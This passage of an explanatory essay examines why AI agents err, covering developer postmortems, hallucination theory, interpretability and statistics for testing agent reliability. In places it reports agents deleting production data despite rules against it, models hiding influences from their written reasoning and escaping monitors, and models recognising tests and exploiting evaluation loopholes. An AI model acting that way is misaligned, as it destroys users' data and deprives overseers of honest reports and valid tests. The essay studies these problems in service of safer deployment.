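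The objection to this view is that people design access controls for the behaviour they expect. A person who wants a figure on skin medicines will email the agency or give up, because breaking into a government server could get them fired or prosecuted. A thief has little reason to attack a portal of aggregate statistics. By the usual standards, it was therefore reasonable to spend more on protecting other systems. OpenAI's agent used an intruder's methods to pursue a researcher's modest aim, which few security plans would have considered. OpenAI has notified 100 or more organisations, which suggests that agents will find weaknesses in many places that human attackers have ignored.

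Some common safeguards also depend on human psychology. Crane complained that Railway did not make the agent type the word DELETE before it wiped the volume. Typing the word gives people a moment to notice a mistake, but an agent that has already generated a delete command could probably generate the word too. Written rules are even weaker, since the PocketOS agent had instructions against destructive actions and carried one out anyway. Human approval would be stronger than either, provided the request went to a person through a channel the agent could not use.

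The objection is persuasive, but it mostly calls for a stricter version of the old remedies. Companies often let trusted employees have more access than they need because they assume these employees will not search unrelated files for a password. Companies should not assume this of an agent. The safe way to set an agent's limits is to consider what damage it could do with every credential it can reach, including those it has no reason to use.

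Even strict limits on an agent's access help only when the harmful action lies outside its job. PocketOS's agent had no need to delete production storage, so a narrower token would have stopped it. But the bank's agent in the earlier example needs to change addresses, so no limit on its access would have prevented the 41 Mill Lane error.

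## How far developers can trace an AI error, and whether trust requires it

To prevent another error like 41 Mill Lane, the bank might ask the model's developer to find the cause. Developers have published some of their investigations into faults in their models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) explain what caused complaints that Claude had got worse, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains what caused an odd verbal habit. But OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* (April 2025), a report on the testing of two new models, described a rise in hallucinations (plausible falsehoods in a model's output) that the company could not explain.

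| Investigation | Symptom | Time to diagnosis | Cause found | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Worse answers, stray Thai or Chinese characters, broken code | 38 days at most from the first bug | Three bugs in the systems that run the models | Engineers could not reproduce one bug on a model it may have affected |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | A forgetful, repetitive coding agent | About seven weeks from the first change to the last fix | Three changes to the product around the model | Why a limit on answer length made the code worse |
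| OpenAI, April 2026 | More and more goblins in answers | Less than six months after staff noticed | A training reward that favoured such words | A newer model had already picked up the habit |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Twice the earlier hallucination rate on questions about people | No diagnosis at publication | None, though the model made more claims overall | The cause |

### Faults in the software around the model

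A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and ordinary software picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. One of the bugs that Anthropic found in 2025 affected this selection step. The company splits its models across several chips, which must all identify the same token as the most probable. Some calculations ran at a different precision from others, so the chips sometimes got different results and the most probable token was left out of the selection. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. Its engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but this exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens.

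A bug like this could send a bank card to the wrong house even if the model had made no mistake. Suppose the model gave 14 a probability of 99 per cent and 41 most of the remainder. If the software lost the top candidate, the tool call would probably contain 41, and the bank's log would look just as it would if the model had ranked 41 first. Running the message again might not reveal the cause, because Anthropic found that the bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An error that seems inexplicable may therefore come from an ordinary software bug that only the company running the model can find.

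The other two bugs were simpler. A configuration mistake gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, so a few people who asked in English may have seen a Thai word in the reply. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine change later raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, which concentrated the errors on certain users. A bank that knew only its average failure rate would not expect one customer to get several errors in a row.

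Anthropic's tests missed all this, and it opened an investigation because users kept complaining. It had identified the causes by 12 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Its privacy rules had slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Engineers investigating an error in a patient's chart would presumably face tighter restrictions.

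The faults of 2026 were in the coding agent Claude Code and two related products. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. In March, the company reduced how much the agent reasoned by default before answering, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change in April after users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent.

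Later in March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it delete the reasoning at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to notice, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

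The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic had tested it for weeks and found no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the instructions one at a time, and found that this line lowered performance by 3 per cent on one test. Anthropic withdrew it without having to explain why brevity made the code worse. A hospital that told its agent to keep chart summaries short could make them worse in the same way, and might not have a test that would detect the problem.

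### A habit learned in training

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming until GPT-5.4 used the word even more. Staff then noticed that many of the mentions were in answers to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of "goblin".

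The cause was in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model towards those with high scores. One score was meant to encourage the nerdy personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined, this score tended to be higher for outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other outputs for the same task. The habit also spread to answers without the nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as examples in later training.

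OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so it instructed its coding tool not to mention goblins.

OpenAI still cannot explain why a particular answer contained a goblin, but it knows enough to prevent most goblins from appearing, which a statistical explanation does not usually make possible. But goblins are unusually easy to investigate because anyone can search for the word and count it. A wrong house number looks like a right one, so investigators would have to check many addresses against the customers' messages before they could see a pattern.

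### The rise that OpenAI could not explain

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people based on public facts, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33 per cent, against 16 per cent for the earlier o1, although it also answered more questions correctly (59 per cent against 47). OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more accurate and more inaccurate ones, and called for more research into the cause.

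The figures fit that observation. If they are shares of all the questions, as the totals suggest, o1 left about 37 questions in every 100 unanswered and o3 only 8. Of the 29 extra answers, 12 were right and 17 were wrong. These figures describe the change but do not identify what in o3's training made it answer more questions. Outsiders had little information with which to investigate. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about new models, noted that as far as he could tell OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA.

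Researchers have since looked for causes in other models. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared several groups of models with and without large-scale reasoning training and found much more hallucination in those that had it. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models generally hallucinated less if they first learned from examples and then went through reinforcement learning, while skipping either stage tended to increase hallucination. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), the most relevant study for agents, found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics alone increased tool hallucination, such as calling a tool that does not exist.

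These findings are hard to reconcile, and nobody outside OpenAI can test them on o3's training. Nine months after o3's release, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still described the effect of full reasoning training on hallucination as debated.

### Why language models hallucinate at all

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more general account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Nature* published a revised version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

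"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The paper generously assumes that every document is true. It then considers a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Half the statements come from the documents, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can do this sorting because it gives each statement a probability. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and as invalid otherwise.

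Let *sorting error* be the share of statements that the model puts in the wrong group, and *generation error* the share of errors in the text it produces. The theorem is:

generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than right, so |V|/|E| is small. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real documents.

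The proof covers two ways a model can sort statements badly. It can accept a false statement, which means giving it a probability above the threshold, so the model will sometimes generate it. It can also reject true statements, which means giving them probabilities below the threshold. In a well-calibrated model, the statements below the threshold have about as much total probability as they have in real documents, so when many truths are among them, that total is large. Each truth can account for only a tiny part of the total, so most of it goes to errors.

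Pretraining makes δ small. If a model consistently gave likely statements too much or too little probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and further training should make that improvement.

Birthdays are the standard example. If the documents never mention a woman's birthday, a model has no pattern from which to work it out. There is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones, so a model that names a date will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common this problem is from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, using an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, about 20 per cent of the birthdays in further documents will probably be new. Their theorem for such facts holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

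generation error ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of facts seen once, *N* is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If *s* is 20 per cent, |E| is 364 (the wrong dates for each birthday) and *N* is a billion, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 19 per cent of birthdays wrong.

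This minimum applies to a model that has only been pretrained. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Later training could teach models to decline more often, but the usual way of grading them rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

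They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing improves the expected score only when the model has more than a 90 per cent chance of being right. In the *Nature* version, they asked four leading models 4,326 factual questions and tested a simple safeguard that generated two answers and withheld them if they disagreed. The reported scores imply that wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from about 28 to 9 per cent of questions, while right answers fell from 71 to 61 per cent. A developer competing on accuracy would be reluctant to adopt this safeguard, though a hospital might welcome it.

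Kalai and colleagues also found that stating the penalty was not enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. A bank should not expect its agent to become suitably cautious just because it is told that mistakes are expensive.

### Why the theory does not explain 41 Mill Lane

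The theorem uses a count from all the training data to set a minimum error rate across all the answers. It can identify a risky kind of fact, such as a birthday mentioned in a single obituary, but not which birthdays a model will get wrong or which wrong dates it will produce. Sometimes it does not explain the error rate either. Books and articles tend to appear many times online, so the theorem sets a low minimum error rate for references, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store titles less reliably than databases do.

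The theory also needs a definition of truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala counted as fact only what the source of the training documents contained, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement not found there. The 2025 paper can treat any plausible falsehood as an error, which is closer to what a bank needs, but the customer's new address would still be in her message, not the training data.

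The right number was in her message, so a missing fact did not cause the 41 Mill Lane error. Kalai and colleagues have a second category for errors where the model is badly suited to the task. The model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out first and gets the answer right. A developer who knows this can avoid letter-counting or choose a better model for it. But an agent that copies thousands of house numbers correctly is not obviously unsuited to the task, and the theory does little more to explain why it reversed one.

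### Looking inside the model and reading its reasoning

Interpretability tools can sometimes explain a single answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute network whose parts correspond more closely to recognisable concepts, then mapped which parts influenced the answer. One path estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the method taught in schools, carrying the one.

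The researchers also found a mechanism for some hallucinations. By default, a circuit in the model makes it decline questions about people, but a familiar name suppresses that circuit. If the model has little other information about the person, it may then make up an answer. The researchers tested this by activating the features for a known name, which made the model produce made-up facts about an unfamiliar person. This comes much closer to tracing a cause than the birthday statistics do.

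The method is far from routine. Lindsey and colleagues said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and tracing even a short prompt could take hours. The substitute network is also an imperfect copy of the real model. Tools have continued to develop, but we can't assume that a developer could trace an error in the summary of a 300-page chart this way.

A reasoning model's written steps are easier to examine and sometimes contain the mistake. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* attributes most of the errors in a sample of 200 cases to incorrect reasoning steps. If the bank's model had written "new address: 41 Mill Lane" before producing the tool call, investigators would know that the digits were reversed by then.

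But written reasoning may omit what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When adding the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Later models may differ, but the January 2026 survey still lists unfaithful reasoning among the known failures of reasoning models.

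An explanation can make an error harder to catch. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) warns that false information is more persuasive when it appears within coherent reasoning. Automated monitors that read a model's reasoning cannot catch an influence that the model never writes down.

### Relying on something nobody can explain

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that proven accuracy can justify relying on an AI system that nobody can explain, as it has with drugs. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and that the mechanism of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, remains unclear. Trials showed that both drugs worked. London also argues that preferring a less accurate AI system because it is easier to explain could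 harm patients.

Plausible explanations can also be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. The theory that these heartbeats led to sudden death was sensible, but no adequate test had shown that suppressing them saved lives. A large trial then found that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased the number of deaths.

London would restrict even an accurate model to the specific tasks on which people have tested it. Evidence that an agent changes addresses reliably would not justify letting it release payments.

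A system can be accurate on a test that measures the wrong thing, which is a difficulty for London's view. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) discusses a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the records because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to treat at home would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others they could not see.

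London could reply that the hospital should test the system in use and measure what happens to patients, as in a drug trial. That would probably reveal the problem, but only after some patients had come to harm. A doctor who could read the rule about asthma would spot the problem beforehand.

Developers often add a second model to explain the first. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that this explanation must be wrong in places, because if it matched the original model perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. She prefers models that people can read directly, and she disputes the common belief that they are less accurate.

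One of her examples concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Three short rules are about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. People may reasonably object to jailing someone on these grounds, but everyone can see what they are, and a defendant can check whether the court has counted the offences correctly.

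Rudin's case is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income, debts and missed payments. A bank deciding whether to lend usually has this kind of data, so it should need a good reason to choose a model it cannot read. Her advice is harder to follow for a customer's message or a doctor's notes, because no short list of rules can interpret free text nearly as well as a language model.

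The bank can still follow part of her advice by dividing up the work. A language model could extract the applicant's income from a payslip, and a readable scoring rule could then make the lending decision. An error in the first step would be unexplained, but a clerk could catch it by comparing the figure with the payslip. Summarizing a long chart is difficult to divide this way, because most of the job is deciding what to leave out.

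### A drug stays the same, but a model may not

Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that an AI system can change after it is tested. A lithium tablet made today has the same active ingredient as the tablets in the trials. But in August 2025, bugs altered the answers that some users received from Claude Sonnet 4 while its name stayed the same, and in 2026 a new default setting and one line of instructions affected Claude Code. People also change how they use an agent, sending it longer messages or asking it for things that nobody tested.

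A bank can reduce this problem by keeping the model version, instructions and tools fixed and retesting whenever one of them changes, although measuring rare errors can take thousands of tests. It could also require its supplier to announce changes, but that would not have helped in August 2025, when Anthropic did not know that its systems had started to degrade some answers. To detect such a fault, the bank would need to keep sending the agent test cases with known answers and watch for a drop in accuracy. After the incident, Anthropic said it would similarly run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

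Medicine already monitors treatments in use. Patients on lithium have regular blood tests because a safe dose is close to a toxic one, and regulators continue to collect reports of side effects after they approve a drug. So the objection does not defeat London's argument, but it means that evidence of accuracy goes out of date much sooner for an AI agent than for a drug, because a supplier can change a model for all its customers in an afternoon.

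### People explain their own errors badly too

If a human clerk had typed 41, she would probably say that she had been tired or had misread the number. The bank would accept this, though she might not know the real cause. In a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They attributed their choices to the quality of the stockings, and nearly all of those asked denied that position could have influenced them.

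It would be inconsistent to demand that developers trace the cause of an AI agent's error but accept "I must have misread it" from a clerk. The agent is in one respect easier to investigate than a clerk, because a developer can run the customer's message through it a thousand times, then change one word and run it a thousand times more.

However, banks trust clerks because they have long experience of the mistakes people make and have built their checks around them, not because clerks explain themselves well. A clerk works slowly enough for a colleague to notice a problem, and she could lose her job if she is careless. Her errors are also mostly independent of other clerks' errors, whereas if ten banks use the same model, a flaw in it could produce the same error at all ten on the same day. This is a common-mode failure, in which a fault in a shared component makes many systems fail together.

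A bank can therefore reasonably let an agent change addresses without knowing why it occasionally gets one wrong, as long as the bank measures how often this happens, checks each new address against the customer's message and can repair the damage. It has more reason to insist on knowing the cause when the agent does something that never appeared in testing, such as closing an account when a customer only asked to change her address. The bank can learn almost nothing about how often that will happen from the failure rate for address changes. It should stop the agent from closing accounts until someone finds the cause or tests for the new error.

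## Measuring agent reliability and the number of tests that assurance needs

A bank that lets an agent change addresses needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes and whether they follow a pattern. Suppose the bank tests two agents on the same 100 requests, five times each, and both get 80 per cent right. Agent A fails on the same 20 requests every time, all of which involve flats with a letter in the number. Agent B can fail on any request, and often succeeds on one it previously got wrong. The bank can send the lettered flats to a clerk and give Agent A the rest, but it cannot make Agent B safe this way because it cannot predict which requests will fail.

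Benchmarks usually measure accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right, and both agents have the same accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve further measures under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The headings come from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

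### The twelve measures

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is consistent. Agent A therefore gets a perfect score. Three other measures compare the types of action an agent takes on each run, the order in which it takes them, and the time and money it uses. An agent that takes its actions in a different order every time is harder for an auditor to check.

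The robustness measures divide an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80 to 60 per cent when customers phrase their requests differently scores 0.75. The researchers reworded the instructions, renamed and reformatted the data, and injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of the agent's tool calls.

An agent can recover from a fault and still do damage. If a payment request times out and the agent retries, it may pay twice. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) includes repeated actions among the failures that can leave a service looking healthy. A standard remedy is to give the request an identifier and reuse it on every retry, so the receiving system recognises the duplicate and pays only once.

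Predictability depends on how well an agent can judge its own work. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. But an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks could achieve this by reporting 80 per cent every time, which would not help the bank decide which address changes to check. Discrimination, a separate measure, is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score about 0.5. The Brier score combines both qualities. If *c* is the agent's confidence as a fraction and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)². When an agent is 90 per cent confident, the penalty for that task, (*c* − *y*)², is 0.01 if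 it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

The two safety measures are the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule and the severity of its violations in the rest. Multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity gives a measure of risk. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three headings into an overall reliability score but leave safety out, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent could still have a high average.

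### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They took 165 tasks from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The second benchmark, τ-bench, is much closer to a bank's work than GAIA. It simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to a customer, looks up bookings and issues refunds. The researchers could use only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

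They ran each task five times and, where a model allowed it, turned off the deliberate randomness in choosing the next token. Results still varied from run to run, partly because small differences in a server's arithmetic can change which token scores highest.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages the results over both benchmarks. Accuracy ranges from 16.7 per cent for the weakest model to 80.0 per cent for the strongest, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lets us compare two generations of its Flash models:

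| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy (per cent) | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

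The newer model is better in most respects, but on GAIA it is much worse at telling its successes from its failures. One possible reason is that it now succeeds on the obviously difficult tasks, so its remaining failures are harder to foresee. On τ-bench, both models are barely better than guessing at telling successes from failures.

For most of the models on τ-bench, reported confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their failures. This is a problem for a bank that hopes to let its agent finish the tasks it is confident about and send the rest to clerks. The bank would do better to send requests to clerks based on things ordinary software can check, such as payment size or a mismatch between the customer's message and the tool call.

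The slow rise in overall reliability is less clear evidence, because it partly reflects how the researchers built the score. The weakest model in the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the most accurate model's 0.85, because it fails many of the same tasks every time. This leaves little room for a good agent to improve its score. The share of tasks that an agent completes on all five attempts would be more useful to a bank. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective and that others could reasonably choose differently.

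They argue that current agents are a long way from always being right, and that until agents reach that point, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The problem might eventually disappear as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent.

The final version of the paper adds results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four are noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency score of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, apparently GAIA. The results exclude Claude Opus 4.8, which the group had not yet tested, and models released since, so they may understate what the best agents can do now.

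Although some measures of reliability have stalled, recent models are better calibrated and break fewer rules, which suggests that developers can improve reliability when they train for it. The most common violation on τ-bench, however, is still an incorrect charge or refund. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the violations, so the counts also include its errors.

The Princeton researchers fixed two problems with their tests. Some agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file on the test system or on public websites, and an earlier version of the researchers' formula scored any task with mixed results as zero for consistency. A bank's own tests are likely to have similar problems. If one in a thousand answers in the bank's answer key is wrong, the bank cannot use it to measure an agent that makes one error in 10,000.

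### What a run of clean tests can prove

According to Rabanser and colleagues, systematic testing with their measures could have revealed the weaknesses behind several public failures before release. In one, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, much as happened at PocketOS. That is easier to claim in hindsight, because a test can miss rare failures. If an agent did something destructive in one attempt in 100, five runs of 26 tasks (130 attempts) would have a 73 per cent chance of catching it at least once. At one attempt in 1,000, the chance would be 12 per cent.

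A test without any failures therefore rules out only failure rates above a certain level, which we can calculate. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of tests. Each test succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so if the tests are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the failure rate at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

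Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. They call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher, *n* tests in a row without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

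To show that its agent gets fewer than one payment in 10,000 wrong, a bank needs 30,000 tests without an error. If one payment goes wrong, it needs about 47,000 tests in total with no further errors, and if two go wrong, about 63,000. The bank should decide the number of tests in advance, because if it keeps adding tests until the result looks good enough, it will approve some agents that should have failed.

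Even this standard allows many errors at the scale of a large bank:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Errors at that rate, with a million payments a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 every 2.7 years |

Running 30,000 tests usually takes less work than checking the results, because each result has to be compared with a right answer. For an address change, ordinary software can compare the result with the customer's message. But a doctor might need half an hour to check one summary of a long medical chart, so checking 30,000 summaries would take 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

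The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A bank that runs 300 saved messages 100 times each has 30,000 results, but they cover only 300 messages. If its agent always fails on lettered flats and no saved message includes one, repeating the tests will not reveal the problem.

Rabanser and colleagues explain why the second assumption is especially hard to meet for AI agents. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. To calculate it, they need an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and a fixed range of operating conditions. A general-purpose agent may meet any website, tool or instruction, so nobody can draw up a representative sample of its work. A bank's agent that only changes customers' addresses is much easier to sample, because the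 bank has records of past requests. Narrow access therefore limits the damage an agent can do and makes its failure rate easier to measure.

An agent may also behave differently in real use because it can recognise when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to do this and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. One precaution is to run the agent on live requests without letting it change anything, then compare its proposed changes with what the clerks did. This removes many of the clues that the agent is being tested, but it cannot show how the agent would react to the results of its own actions.

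### Small errors in long tasks

Many agent tasks involve several steps in sequence, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of completing a 20-step task without an error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. To complete 9,999 out of 10,000 such tasks without an error, it could get only about one step in 200,000 wrong.

These figures assume that the steps fail independently, which is often untrue. Some customers' requests are confusing from beginning to end, so errors may cluster in a few tasks. If all the errors occur in the same 1 per cent of tasks, the agent completes the other 99 per cent perfectly. If no task contains more than one error, the agent completes only 80 per cent perfectly. Every other pattern gives a result between those two, so independence is close to the worst case in this example.

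An agent may also notice and correct a mistake, which the calculation ignores. Testing whole tasks is safer than multiplying the success rates of their steps, but a bank can still use the multiplication to identify possible problems. If a supplier advertises 99 per cent accuracy per step and proposes a 20-step task, the bank should ask how often the agent completes the whole task correctly.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

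Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, proving this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 342 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing software to the very low failure rates needed in life-critical systems would take impractically long, even with many copies running at once. Engineers can also record how quickly they find and fix bugs and extrapolate the trend, but Butler and Finelli found that reaching such a low failure rate this way would still take an impractical amount of testing.

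The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions produce. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But showing that the failures are independent is as hard as measuring the tiny failure rate directly, and there is evidence that they are not. In a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same specification. In a million test cases, several versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

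A bank would face the same difficulty if it used a second AI model to check the first. Suppose the agent gets one address in 1,000 wrong and the checking model misjudges one in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected error in a million addresses, but only if the two models' errors are independent. If both models tend to fail on the same confusing messages, the checker might miss one in ten of the agent's errors, and one address in 10,000 would be wrong and undetected. The check would still be worth having, but it would let through 100 times as many errors as the multiplication predicted. The bank can measure the checker's miss rate by collecting the agent's known errors and counting how many the checker catches.

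Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. They argued that if a system has run for some time without failing, a rational assessor who had no strong opinion beforehand should give it only about a 50 per cent chance of running for the same time again without failing.

The result is easy to derive if an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After *n* clean payments, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is about *n*/(*n* + *m*). A bank that has tested 30,000 payments without an error therefore has about a 50 per cent chance that the next 30,000 will also be clean. If it handles a million payments a day, its chance of getting through the first day without an error is about 3 per cent.

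An assessor who has good reasons to trust the system before testing it can be more optimistic. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a test of practical length adds very little confidence at the level aviation requires, which is less than one failure in a billion hours. To believe after the test that the system meets that level, the assessor must have been nearly convinced beforehand by other evidence.

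In aviation, much of the assurance comes from knowing how the aircraft works. Engineers measure how often individual parts fail, add backups, and calculate which combinations of failures would be catastrophic. Regulators prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. For software, they require the developer to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, with the strictest rules for the most critical programs. They do not require a measured failure rate of one in a billion. Rabanser and colleagues note that the industry's software standard also calls for deterministic behaviour, so the same inputs should always produce the same outputs. Once aircraft are in service, investigators look for the causes of accidents, and regulators can order changes across a whole fleet.

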